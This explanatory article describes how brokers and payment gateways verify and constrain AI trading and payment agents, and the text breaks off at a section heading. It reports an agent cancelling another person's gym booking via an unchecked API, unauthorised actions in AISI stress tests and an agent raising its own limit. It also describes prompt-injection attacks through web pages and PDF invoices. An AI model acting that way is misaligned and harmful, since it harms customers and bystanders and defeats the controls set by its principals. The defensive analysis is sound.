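# How financial gateways check third-party trading and payment agents before they act

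## Third-party software that can trade and pay, and the gateway in front of it

A third-party agent is software from outside a financial institution that acts on a customer's account there. The term covers both a trading bot that buys whenever a price falls by a set amount and an AI model that places orders based on its analysis of the news. Both have execution rights, meaning the customer has allowed them to place orders or move money, not only to read balances. Read-only software may leak a customer's data, but software with execution rights can also lose the customer's savings. The loss is often hard to reverse, because a completed trade involves another party and no central office can recall a typical cryptocurrency transfer.

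Brokers, exchanges, banks and wallet providers that admit third-party agents need a checkpoint, called the gateway, between the agent and the system that trades or pays. The gateway receives each request and either passes it on or stops it. It has fairly little information to use: the credentials sent with the request, the request itself, market prices, and the mandate, which is the recorded instruction and limits under which the customer lets the agent act. The computation that led to the request usually ran on another company's servers. How much a gateway can establish from this information before the money moves is an open question.

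### From exchange keys to market access

The simplest arrangement is the exchange key. A customer of a cryptocurrency exchange generates an API key (an API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands through which one program operates another), pastes it into a bot, and chooses what the key permits, such as reading balances, trading, and perhaps withdrawing. The exchange then treats any request that carries the key as the customer's own. The weakness, a commentator writes in SC Media's *The API was built for applications*, is that the key stands for "one undifferentiated actor". The exchange cannot tell whether an order came from the customer, the application, a particular agent, or a thief with a copy of the key. But a simple bot does at least run on fixed rules, so someone who reads its code can know what it will do.

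Professional trading firms have a different route. Stock exchanges deal only with their members, so a firm that is not a member reaches the market through a broker that is. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) described how brokers gave customers a "special pass", called a market participant identifier, that gave them direct access to the exchange. In the riskiest form of this practice, which the SEC acted against, nobody at the broker checked the orders on their way. Traders called this "naked" access, the term used in the title of Morgan Lewis' *SEC Approves Rule Banning ‘Naked Access’ to Trading Centers* (2010). The orders went out under the broker's identifier whether the customer's software had excellent safeguards or none.

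The SEC proposed the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in January 2010 and adopted it that November, after receiving 47 comment letters. According to WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010), the SEC was worried that not every broker properly controlled the risks of giving clients market access. The rule requires brokers to run their own risk controls on their clients' trading. It applies both to sponsored access, where a client's orders bypass the broker's trading systems, and to direct market access, where they pass through them.

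The SEC put the duty on the firm with market access rather than vetting every client's software itself. It concluded that someone other than the owner had to check the orders a trading algorithm sent, even though the algorithms of 2010 were mostly conventional programs that their owners could read line by line.

### AI agents in retail accounts

In the newest arrangement, a retail customer connects a general-purpose AI assistant to a brokerage account and gives the assistant instructions in ordinary language. The connection commonly runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, launched in 2024. MCP lets an AI model find and call the functions of an outside service. Lincoln Murr, head of AI product at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, describes it as a "nice wrapper" on top of APIs in Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments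 with new MCP for Base network* (2026).

With a bare API, a programmer specifies in advance which command runs under which condition. The MCP wrapper leaves that choice to the model. The broker publishes a list of tools, such as one that fetches a balance and one that places an order, and the model selects among them and fills in the amounts during a conversation. There is therefore no written rule that someone could inspect to see what will produce the next order.

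Robinhood (2026), a US retail broker, opened its platform to such agents on 27 May 2026. The customer opens a dedicated account, deposits money in it and connects an agent. The agent can trade only in that account and with that money. The customer gets a notification of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. At launch the product handled only shares, with options, cryptocurrency and futures to follow. A companion product gives the agent a virtual credit card. The customer sets its spending limit and can choose to approve each purchase manually. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a product vice-president at the company, told Fortune (2026) that the first wave was for technically skilled early adopters who would bring their own tools.

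Robinhood's support page *Agentic Trading overview* lists Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor and Grok among the platforms that can connect. According to the page, a connected agent can trade only in the dedicated account, but it can read the positions, balances, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. The dedicated account therefore limits how much a bad agent can lose, but does not limit what it can learn and pass on.

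Whether a person reviews each order depends partly on settings. At launch, Robinhood promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". It warns on its support page that an agent can trade without confirmation if its owner has told it to act without asking. A later product page, *Put institutional power to work*, advertises trade approvals that are on by default. By then, according to Finder's review, Robinhood had also added its own agents to the app, alongside third-party ones.

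Robinhood's launch disclosures state that the company does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the outside agents, and that customers bear the trading losses. Robinhood can check what the agents send it, but it makes no promise about anything that happened earlier. Some firms have responded to the same problem by refusing outside agents altogether.

Coinbase followed on 11 June with Coinbase for Agents. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) describes it as a separate account for the agent rather than a feature of the main app. Once the user links an existing Coinbase account and sets spending limits, the agent can trade and pay. Murr said in The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade* that users could confine an agent to an isolated space and cap its transactions and withdrawals. Finer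 rules, such as a maximum trade size or a list of what the agent may interact with, were not available at launch but were due "soon".

Software agents can make too many payments for a person to check each one. Coinbase's agent can pay for data and computing power through x402, a protocol for small automatic payments over the internet. The Next Web's *Coinbase launches an AI agent that can trade crypto* reports that x402 had handled 75 million transactions worth $24 million in the previous 30 days, or about 29 payments a second at an average of 32 cents each. These figures cover the whole protocol and do not show how many payments served a real purpose, but even a small fraction of that traffic would be too much for customers to approve one payment at a time. Software therefore has to make most of these decisions, leaving people to review only the exceptions.

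### One customer, one rebalancing order

One of the sample prompts Robinhood offers its customers is a request to rebalance a portfolio to 20% in one holding and 80% in another. Suppose a customer with $100,000 in her account tells her agent to hold 60% in a stock fund and 40% in a bond fund. Her mandate also sets four limits.

After some months, the holdings have drifted to $66,000 in stocks and $34,000 in bonds. This example keeps the total at $100,000 to simplify the arithmetic. The right action is to sell $6,000 of the stock fund and buy $6,000 of the bond fund, which restores the 60/40 split.

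| Term of the mandate | Limit | The correct rebalance |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single order | $10,000 | Two orders of $6,000 each |
| Total in 24 hours | $25,000 | $12,000, if sales and purchases both count |
| Slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price obtained) | 0.5% | At most $30 on each $6,000 order |
| Stop on losses | 5% | Not reached; trading stops if the account falls to $95,000 |

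If the agent gets the direction wrong, it sells $6,000 of bonds and buys $6,000 of stocks. This leaves the customer with $72,000 in stocks and $28,000 in bonds, twice as far from her target as before. Every entry in the right-hand column stays the same. The order sizes and turnover are unchanged, the prices may be excellent, and the account has lost nothing yet. A gateway that checks only the four limits would therefore pass these orders just as it would the correct ones. To catch the error, it also needs the customer's instructions and has to work out how the orders would change her holdings.

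The agent's login tells the gateway nothing either way, since the same agent, with the same valid credentials, could send either pair.

### Zero trust, and why a valid credential settles so little

Computer security has a principle, called zero trust, for cases where a valid login proves too little. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) set it out in *Zero Trust Architecture*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as Special Publication 800-207. Older corporate networks relied on a perimeter firewall to keep strangers out, and machines inside it trusted one another, so an attacker who got through could move around with little hindrance. The Jericho Forum, a 2004 industry group, publicised the case against relying on the firewall, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later gave zero trust its name.

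Under zero trust, where a request came from and who owns the machine that sent it are not reasons to trust it. Rose and colleagues tell defenders to assume that an attacker is already present, to give each party access only to what it needs, and to keep authenticating and authorising requests as they arrive. They call the parties that make requests "subjects" and explicitly include applications and other non-human entities, so a customer's AI agent fits the definition.

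The NIST design divides the work between two components. The policy decision point decides whether to grant a request, and the policy enforcement point, which sits in the request's path, opens or blocks the connection accordingly. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is Zero Trust Architecture?*, the user never connects directly to the application, only to an enforcement point, which must get permission from the decision point before letting the user through. According to NETSCOUT's *Interpreting NIST SP 800-207*, a part of the decision point called the policy engine makes the decision.

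At a broker, the enforcement point would be whatever component holds the live connection to the market. It should be small and simple, since its only job is to send nothing without an approval. The decision point can be as complex as the broker likes. It can consult the mandate, the day's earlier orders and current prices, and engineers can revise its rules without touching the market connection. If a breakdown prevents a decision from arriving, the enforcement point sends no order. A limit that exists only on the customer's screen does not stop an agent that connects directly to the server. The SC Media commentator describes this as a typical gap in brokerage systems, where the interface presents order limits as suggestions and the server does not reject orders that exceed them.

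The same commentary describes an incident in Melbourne. A man had his AI assistant, which ran on the agent software OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude, book him into a gym class, and later asked it to move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the gym's booking API did not check whether a caller had the right to cancel another member's reservation, so it cancelled the reservation of the person just ahead of him. This moved him from fourth place to third, and the agent could not undo the cancellation. The incident involved no stolen password and no malice by the customer, only a rule that the gym presumably had but its server did not enforce.

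Some evidence suggests this was not a one-off. The commentator reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 122 evaluation runs of agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. These were deliberate stress tests, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer's agent would misbehave, but they show that capable models from leading developers will sometimes take unauthorised actions in pursuit of a goal.

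An ordinary program's behaviour last month is decent evidence of how it will behave today, because it runs the same code and follows the same rule. An AI model with tools may treat the same instruction differently on two days because it has read a news page, its conversation has grown longer, or its developer has updated it. A record of sensible orders is therefore a poor reason to approve the next one unchecked. Zero trust suits these agents because the gateway checks each order instead of relying on a prediction of the agent's behaviour.

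The principle has a gap when applied to trading and payments instead of office networks. Rose and colleagues write mainly about access to data and services, and their abstract places authentication and authorisation *before a session begins*. A broker who read that loosely could check the agent carefully at nine in the morning and then accept whatever it sends until the close. For an agent with execution rights, it is more sensible to check each order or payment.

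Even then, access control usually checks only whether a subject may use a resource. The customer's agent may use the order system and trade both funds, so the correct rebalance and the reversed one both pass. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* argues that the largest financial risk to companies will likely come from an agent that does exactly what it has permission to do. Zero trust requires checking every request, but the rules for what to check have to come from another source.

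### SAFR as a map of the gateway

One recent attempt to fill in the contents comes from Singapore. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper with a group of financial institutions and technology firms, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Banks are not required to follow it. In its announcement, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), MAS calls it an industry white paper. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) states that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not signal what future guidance will contain.

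"Runtime" means the moment when a working agent is about to act, as opposed to the earlier moment when a committee approves its use. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that the regulator emphasizes runtime because agents increasingly act faster than people can practically oversee. To address this, SAFR places a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution.

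The fullest public outline is *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), also from a law firm, Rajah & Tann Asia. Its central element is the governance envelope, a structured record that is sent with each proposed action and contains what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. For the $100,000 customer, it might record that the agent intends to sell $6,000 of the stock fund and buy $6,000 of the bond fund because stocks stand at 66% against a target of 60%, based on holdings and prices as of this minute. This stated intent gives the gateway something definite to test, but it is only a claim. An agent that has misread the instruction, or that someone has manipulated, can attach a sensible explanation to the reversed order.

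Four components then work on the envelope:

- Agent identity ties the proposed action to a registered agent and checks it against that agent's entry in a registry. This happens before any other evaluation.
- The controls repository is the institution's rulebook. Its contents come from company policy, regulation, product rules and mandates that users provide, so the customer's 60/40 target and her four limits would sit here.
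- The disposition engine tests the action against the relevant controls and produces one of four outcomes.
- The audit log records every decision in a form to which the institution can only add, and in which later tampering would show.

The possible outcomes are deny, escalate, auto-execute and observe. In the example, the correct $6,000 sale would execute automatically. The gateway would deny a $12,000 sale because it exceeds the order limit. Escalation, which holds the request until a person decides, would suit a sale whose envelope lists "customer needs cash" as the reason when the customer hasn't mentioned needing cash.

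With "observe," the action goes ahead and the system flags it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore. A gateway might use it for the first few small orders from a newly connected agent. This helps an institution learn where its rules are too loose, but it doesn't protect the customer from a mistaken order, because the trade is done before anyone reviews it.

The disposition engine corresponds to a decision point in the NIST design. None of the four components is itself an enforcement point, and where enforcement happens depends on how an institution installs SAFR. Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install it. With native integration, the agent itself produces the governance record before each action, while in the gateway model a separate layer intercepts the agent's outgoing API calls.

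Native integration may be good enough for software that a bank built itself, since the bank can make its own agent fill in the record. A broker cannot rewrite a customer's copy of ChatGPT, so third-party agents call for interception, which can stop an order when the agent skips the record. But a bare order to sell $6,000 of a fund includes an amount and a name but no reason, so the broker has to require a reason as part of the request or reconstruct one from the mandate and the holdings.

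SAFR seems designed mainly for institutions' own agents. MAS describes mandates and risk boundaries "set by financial institutions", and in two of the three groups of uses it reports, agents prepare material inside the firm: assessments of documents in wealth management, and insights and drafts for client staff. Only in the third, payments and treasury operations, do agents carry out transactions. The white paper includes examples from Mastercard, Visa, Circle, Ant International, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore. But the announcement gives no figures on how many bad actions the checkpoints stopped or how many good ones they held up, so SAFR is better evidence of what a gateway should contain than of how well one works.

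Most of the map also applies to a retail broker. A rulebook can hold a customer's limits as easily as a treasury department's, and an audit log works the same way for both. Agent identity, which SAFR checks before anything else, is harder. A bank can keep a register of the agents it has built or bought, each with an owner and a known purpose, but Robinhood's customers can connect from any platform that supports MCP, using an agent the broker has never examined and does not commit to monitoring.

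## Establishing which agent is asking and what it may do

A retail broker has to identify an agent by the credential that comes with each request. The table lists five kinds, from weakest to strongest.

| Credential | What a thief could do with it | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own password | Anything she can do, if he also gets past any second login step | Change the password and end open sessions, which cuts off every other tool that uses it |
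| One API key shared by several programs | Whatever the key permits, possibly including withdrawals | Delete the key, which stops all the programs |
| An API key limited to trading | Place harmful trades, but not withdraw money | Delete the key |
| A short-lived token with narrow permissions | Use those few permissions until the token expires | Cancel one agent's access, or wait |
| A registered agent's signature on each request | Nothing, unless he gets the agent's private key or control of the agent | Remove the agent's key from the register |

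Unlike a thief, a faulty agent holds its credential legitimately, so only narrower permissions can restrain it, not stronger proof of identity.

### Agents that log in as the customer

The crudest way to connect an agent is to give it the customer's username and password. The agent logs in to the broker's website and clicks the buttons a person would click. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), a bank's systems cannot distinguish such an agent from the customer. The agent has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail.

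A gateway cannot enforce an agent's limits if it mistakes the agent's request for the customer's own. In the example of the customer with $100,000, the $10,000 order limit applies only to her agent. She herself may sell her whole $66,000 stock fund in one order and wire the proceeds to another bank. If the agent logs in as her, the gateway applies her rules, so the agent may do the same.

Revoking access is clumsy too. In November 2025, Charles Schwab, the US broker, made clients who had shared their logins with outside data firms reset them, as described in The Daily Upside's *Schwab Requires Customers to Update Login Credentials Shared with Third-Party Platforms*. This kind of reset locks out every tool that used the old password, including those the client wants to keep. It may also fail to keep an agent out, since banks often remember devices that have logged in before. National Law Review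 suggests that banks be able to reset those device registrations as well when a customer asks them to cut off an agent.

Schwab has since decided to keep such agents out altogether. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, told a conference on 28 October 2026 that the firm blocks agents that try to log in on clients' behalf, as Cohen reported in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (2026). He said that a particular agent might try 30, 40 or 50 times a week. Earlier that month he had cited 10 to 20 blocked attempts a week to move client money. The two figures measure different things, so they are poor evidence of growth. Both are tiny compared with the 10.7 million trades Schwab handles a day. They also cover only the agents that Schwab recognised, and it has no way to count the ones it missed. An agent that works through the browser on a customer's own computer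 probably leaves few traces.

Wurster calls these agents "rogue", which is debatable. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, a banking source cautioned to Reuters that a bank cannot automatically call an agent's actions unauthorised if the customer shared her login voluntarily. The article mentions no confirmed case of a customer losing money this way, so the security argument for blocking rests on what such an agent could do.

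Banks also have a commercial reason to block agents. National Law Review cites a warning that agents could move household savings from accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%, and one estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. When the broker Fidelity took similar steps against shared logins in 2025, the head of Pontera, one of the affected firms, called it an "anticompetitive power grab". Still, a bank without this commercial motive would face the same technical problem.

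Schwab's answer is to build its own MCP connection, through which agents connect openly as agents. Wurster said the firm controls how agents authenticate and when they may connect, and does not let them move money. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that this last restriction comes from the permissions Schwab applies. MCP does not by itself make a connection read-only.

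IBTimes UK described the planned connection as one for balances and research, but it soon included trading. On 12 November, Charles Schwab's *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server* (2026) introduced a pilot for selected clients who use Claude. Those whose accounts have access to thinkorswim, Schwab's trading platform, can also prepare, place and manage trades. Schwab says clients will stay "in-the-loop", but does not say whether that means approving each order.

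So Schwab would try to block Claude if it logged in with a client's password, but it lets Claude trade for the same client over MCP. Over MCP, Schwab can tell which requests come from the agent and hold them to narrower rules, though the model itself is no safer.

Meta, whose personal assistant Muse prompted much of the banks' concern, is working on a protocol called Poppy that would signal to companies when an agent is acting for a customer. That could help with agents whose makers cooperate, but a fraudster would leave the signal out.

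### Keys, tokens and signatures

An API key marks a request as coming from software. But if a customer pastes the same key into a trading bot, a tax program and an AI assistant, and a strange order arrives, she can only stop it by deleting the key, which stops all three programs. Giving each program its own key solves most of this, but many keys have no expiry date, so one she forgot about years ago may still work.

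Switching off withdrawals prevents the simplest kind of theft, but a thief can still steal money with a trading-only key. He can offer a rarely traded coin from his own account at ten times its usual price, then use the stolen key to make the victim's account buy it. The money leaves as a trading loss instead of a withdrawal. Limiting the key to the customer's two funds would prevent this if the funds are large and heavily traded, because the thief could not set their price. It would not protect her from an agent that sells and rebuys those funds all day, losing a little on each trade.

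A token is a credential that the broker issues to one program after the customer logs in on the broker's own page, so the program never receives her password. Charles Schwab announced connections of this kind in 2020 with Intuit (the maker of TurboTax) and two other firms. Clients chose which accounts each firm could reach, and could review or change that access at any time.

Those connections were for downloading data. A token for a trading agent needs finer permissions, and SC Media points to a scheme from Anthropic that classifies each action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked. The customer might always allow her agent to read balances and trade the two funds within her limits, require approval to trade any other security, and block withdrawals.

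Short-lived tokens limit the damage from theft, because a thief who copies a 15-minute token can use it for at most 15 minutes. But the program usually also holds a longer-lived credential for fetching new tokens, and the broker has to cancel that as well. Some gateways also check only a token's signature and expiry time, without looking it up in a central list, so a cancelled token keeps working until it expires. In 15 minutes, an agent that places one order a second could place 900 orders.

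Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it, but signed requests remove that weakness. The agent uses a private key to sign the exact contents of each request. The gateway checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create signatures. If someone intercepts a signed order to sell $6,000 of the stock fund and changes the amount to $60,000, the signature will no longer match. The agent also includes the time and a single-use number in each request so that the gateway can refuse repeats.

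The gateway also needs a register that links each public key to an agent. SAFR's identity check assumes that an institution has one. A retail broker could build its own by recording a key whenever a customer connects an agent. It could then cut off that agent at its next request without affecting the customer's login or other software. The register could also be public. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) discusses registers based on ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes ERC-8004 as a draft with limited deployment as of early 2026.

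A registry entry shows which key belongs to which agent, but not whether anyone has examined how the agent behaves. If the agent runs on an AI company's servers, the key may well belong to the company, which can replace the underlying model without changing the key.

### How a signed mandate works

The agent's signature identifies the sender but does not prove that the customer agreed to anything. Gong argues that a market also needs information on who authorised an action and what mandate constrained it. A signed mandate provides this information in a form the gateway can check without calling the customer.

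The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, shows how this can work for purchases. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* covers both purchases that the customer approves on the spot and purchases that the agent makes while she is away. When she is away, the process runs like this:

1. The agent turns her request into a draft that sets out what it may buy and on what conditions, such as the permitted sellers and a price range. AP2 calls this an open mandate, because there is no specific purchase yet.
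2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen with no language model behind it, shows her the draft. She confirms it, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface signs it.
3. The signed mandate includes the agent's public key, so another agent that obtains a copy cannot use it.
4. Once the agent has found a suitable purchase, it writes a closed mandate with the exact amount and payee, signs that with its own key, and sends both documents.
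5. The gateway checks the signature on the open mandate, checks that the agent's signature matches the key named there, checks that the mandate has not expired, and tests the purchase against every condition.

In AP2, several parties share the gateway's work. The merchant checks the goods, and the company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment. They must use deterministic code for these checks, so the same purchase and mandate always produce the same answer, and a persuasive message from the agent can't change it. If a condition is unresolved, the merchant or the credential supplier can return an error that brings the customer back to approve the purchase herself.

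The main strength of this method is that the signature check fails if the agent alters the open mandate, for example by raising a price limit from $100 to $1,000. But AP2 also accepts mandates that the agent's provider signs with its own key, if the provider is on a list of trusted companies. That signature proves only that the provider claims to have the customer's consent, which is weaker evidence, especially in a dispute between the two.

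Mandate expiry is awkward for long-term investing. AP2 recommends that an open mandate last no longer than the task requires, and the sample in its documentation, for limited-edition sneakers, expires after one hour. A customer who wants to hold a 60/40 portfolio for years would have to keep signing new mandates or accept one with a long life. AP2 does allow a mandate to be used repeatedly, such as for up to 12 monthly payments. But a mandate's signature remains cryptographically valid after the customer cancels it, so the gateway must check a long-lived mandate against a list of cancelled ones each time it is used.

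A signature also doesn't show how often the agent has used the mandate. Under AP2, the party that checks a mandate for recurring payments should track its earlier uses. To prevent double purchases, AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until the agent has a receipt showing that the previous one failed. But AP2's documentation also treats an AI agent as a potential attacker, so a gateway should keep its own record of the mandates it has honoured, even for single purchases, rather than rely on the agent to follow this rule.

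### Which schemes are in use

AP2 has a specification and working code samples, but there is little sign of everyday use. Google has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards, and released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made in the customer's absence (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Lumar (2026), which tracks how ready websites are for AI agents, rated AP2 as in "early pilots" on 28 July 2026 and listed no verified third-party production deployment.

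Mastercard's scheme, Verifiable Intent, is at a similar stage. Mastercard developed it with Google as a tamper-proof log of the agent actions a user has authorised, and it is compatible with AP2. The log is most useful after a purchase, when someone asks whether the customer agreed to it. Mastercard has contributed the scheme to FIDO too. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that FIDO set up two groups in April to write common standards for agent authentication and payments. Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, according to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026), so the two card networks will have a large influence on what merchants and banks eventually check.

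Visa appears to be further along, with a product that is at least partly deployed. The Universal Commerce Protocol blog, which Visa does not publish, reported in June 2026 that Visa had connected its agent payments to ChatGPT. Even if that is correct, the connection is weak evidence of how thoroughly Visa checks an agent's authority before a payment goes through.

*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes Trustless Intent Verification for Autonomous Agents (TIVA), which would move the checks from a company's gateway into a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money. The customer signs a credential that allows, say, spending of up to 5 ETH (Ethereum's currency) a day on cloud services. For a particular task, she can sign a mandate in advance, such as up to three units of an item at $100 each from one seller before a set date. The agent attaches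 the mandate to its payment request. The contract checks her signature and the item, quantity, price, seller and date, and pays only if everything passes. A registry on the blockchain records any credentials she has revoked.

Acharya argues that this stops impersonation because an attacker would need both the agent's key and the customer's. This seems too optimistic. The agent may store the signed mandate, so someone who breaks into its machine could take both the mandate and the agent's key, although the mandate's limits would still apply. Someone who steals the customer's key could perhaps sign a credential for their own agent, unless the contract makes it hard to add one. Acharya supports the design with a qualitative security analysis, not with trials under attack. The contract can also protect only money that it holds, so it can't protect an ordinary brokerage account.

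None of these schemes was built for managing a portfolio. AP2 is designed for a checkout, with goods and a seller. Others can define new kinds of condition if they supply a format and a procedure for testing whether the condition is met, so a broker could in principle add "each order must move the account towards 60/40". For now, the brokers and exchanges that admit agents mostly describe permissions and account settings on their own servers, rather than documents that the customer signs.

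### Limits that the agent cannot change

Server settings can work as well as a signed mandate if the agent can't edit them. Suppose the customer's $10,000 order limit is in her agent's configuration file. The agent decides that it needs to sell $12,000 of the stock fund, hits the limit, and raises it as another step in finishing the job. An agent with a goal and write access can do this without malice, as in the Melbourne gym incident. An attacker who took control of the agent would presumably change the limit first.

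In November 2026, Coinbase added a set of Agent Controls that avoid this. The Paypers reports that the limits, including a maximum trade size, run on Coinbase's servers and not inside the agent. Customers change them in the app or on the website, using their password and two-factor authentication. They can ask the agent where to find the controls, but the agent cannot change them through its connection.

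AP2 applies the same separation by barring language models from the screen where the customer signs. An agent that could press "approve" for her could give itself any mandate.

The separation fails if the customer has given the agent her login. Two-factor authentication may not help, because an agent that reads her email or text messages might find the code there, and one that works inside her logged-in browser may not need a code at all. The agent could then raise its own limits through the page she uses. So Coinbase's arrangement depends on keeping agents from logging in as customers, which is what Schwab is trying to do. A broker could add some protection by delaying any limit increase by a day while letting reductions take effect at once.

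### What a valid identity leaves open

A correctly identified agent with a valid mandate can still send the wrong order, sometimes because the mandate itself is wrong. Under AP2 the agent drafts the mandate, and the customer may not read it closely. Suppose the agent swaps the two targets, so that the draft reads 40% stocks and 60% bonds, and she approves it with her fingerprint after only a glance. The signed mandate calls for the sale of $26,000 of her stock fund, and each order would arrive with a valid signature from the right agent. Her limits would spread the sale and the matching purchase over at least three days, and the notifications might alert her in that time.

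In other cases the mandate is right, but something misleads the agent later. For example, it might read a web page where someone has planted an instruction to sell bonds. The genuine agent then signs the order, and no key has been stolen. The broker can revoke the agent's access within seconds, but only after someone notices the problem.

Acharya concedes that an agent under TIVA could still act in undesirable ways within its allowed scope, and hopes that careful mandates will reduce the risk. But a carefully worded mandate cannot rule out the reversed rebalance, because which fund to sell depends on the day's holdings, which no credential contains.

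## Working out what a request would actually do

To catch the reversed rebalance, the gateway needs the decoded action, which is what the request would do if the trading or payment system carried it out. The request may also come with the agent's stated intent, such as "sell stocks to get back to 60%", but the system doesn't act on that.

An agent's description of a payment can differ from what the transaction would do, even when the agent's developer is honest. In an example from the security firm Halborn's 2026 report *Securing AI Agents In Financial Infrastructure*, an attacker hides text in a normal-looking PDF invoice that tells a company's payment agent to change the recipient. The agent would probably still describe the payment as settling a supplier's invoice, and only the account number would show that the money was going elsewhere. Halborn writes that it repeatedly finds signing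 systems at banks, custodians and payment providers that rely on an agent's stated intent instead of the decoded transaction. Halborn sells security reviews, and this is its impression from that work, not a measured rate.

A gateway therefore has to apply its limits to the decoded action. If an agent describes a $6,000 sale but attaches a $60,000 sell order, a gateway that checks the description against the $10,000 limit will approve the order.

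### The fields of a checkable request

A broker can make decoding easier by refusing any request that leaves out something it needs. Suppose a share of the customer's stock fund costs $50. Her agent's correct sale would look like this:

| Field | Value | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The account she opened for the agent | An order that draws on her other savings |
| Instrument | The stock fund's exact identifier | A different fund with a similar name |
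| Side | Sell | The reversed rebalance |
| Quantity and unit | 120 shares | A dollar amount entered as a number of shares |
| Price bound | At least $49.75 a share | A sale at whatever price happens to be on offer |
| Destination | The cash balance of the same account | Proceeds sent to someone else |
| Expiry | One minute after the request | An old order that no longer fits her holdings |
| Reason | Stocks are at 66%, target 60% | A claim that her actual holdings contradict |

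A mistake in the unit can let an order past a limit it should have failed. Suppose the agent wants to sell $600 of the fund but enters 600 shares. A gateway that compares only the number 600 with her limit of $10,000 will pass the order. The order would sell $30,000 of the fund, three times her limit, and she owns enough shares for it to go through.

The reason field is the only one that doesn't affect the trade. The gateway can check the 66% against her holdings, but it should never relax a limit because the reason sounds good.

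Decoding an ordinary brokerage order is fairly easy, because the broker built the order system and knows what each command does. Blockchain transactions are harder to decode because they often call a smart contract that somebody else wrote, and a function's name may not match what its code does.

### Tying an approval to one request

Even if the gateway decodes a request correctly, the agent might get approval for one request and then submit another. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, proposes two standard documents to prevent this. The Transaction Intent Schema is a form for the request. The Policy Decision Record (PDR) is a signed verdict on it. (Mao and colleagues use the initials PDR for something else, a receipt which proves that a payment went through.)

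If the customer's two funds were blockchain tokens, with the bond fund at $25, the process would run as follows:

1. The agent fills in the schema. It offers exactly 120 stock tokens, asks for at least 238.8 bond tokens in return (240 less her 0.5% slippage allowance) and sets a deadline.
2. A policy engine, which is separate from the agent, tests the request against its rules, such as spending limits and permitted venues.
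3. If the request passes, the engine signs a record that contains its approval, an expiry time, the name of the signer who may act on it, and a hash of the completed schema. It may add tighter constraints, such as an earlier deadline.
4. The agent takes both documents to the signer, the component that controls the key to the customer's tokens.
5. The signer checks the engine's signature, the expiry time and that the record names this signer. It computes the hash of the schema again, compares the result with the hash in the record, and enforces any added constraints.
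6. Only then does the signer create and submit the transaction.

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Changing the document changes the hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second document with the same hash. So if the agent gets approval for the correct rebalance and then presents the reversed one, the hashes won't match and the signer will refuse. Algithami calls this attack "PDR swapping".

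Honest programs must also produce the same hash for the same request, so they need strict rules for how to write the request. If one program writes an amount as 6000 and another writes it as 6000.00, the hashes will differ. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposal for payments in general, lists what these rules must specify, including the order of the fields and how to write currencies, decimals, timestamps and empty fields.

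The hash shows only that the request is the one the engine approved, not that the request was sensible or that the description inside it is accurate. Algithami's schema includes a plain-language preview for the user, and the paper's example seems to contain an error. The preview describes a deposit of 1,000 USDC, a digital token worth about a dollar, but the amount field holds 100,000,000, which is 100 USDC because the token has six decimal places. A hash of that document would still match. A gateway should therefore generate the preview from the other fields instead of accepting the agent's text.

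A matching hash also doesn't stop an agent from presenting the same approved request twice. The schema has a field for a single-use number to guard against such repeats, but the reference version makes both this field and the recipient of a swap optional. A cautious gateway would require both.

The schema describes the result the agent requests and leaves the exact steps to the signer or to specialised trading firms, so a faulty component could still turn an approved schema into a bad transaction. *Provable Authority* deals with this by putting more into the hash, including the source and destination accounts, the fees and details specific to the payment network. The last component before the network independently rebuilds the hash and compares it with the approved one before submitting anything.

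Neither proposal is an established standard. Algithami's plan allows six months for specifications and schedules the first production use, by at least five operators, for months 13 to 18. A broker that runs its own policy engine and order system could get much of the benefit sooner by keeping each approved order on its server and sending that copy to the market, so the agent cannot swap it for another.

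### Simulation and the gap before execution

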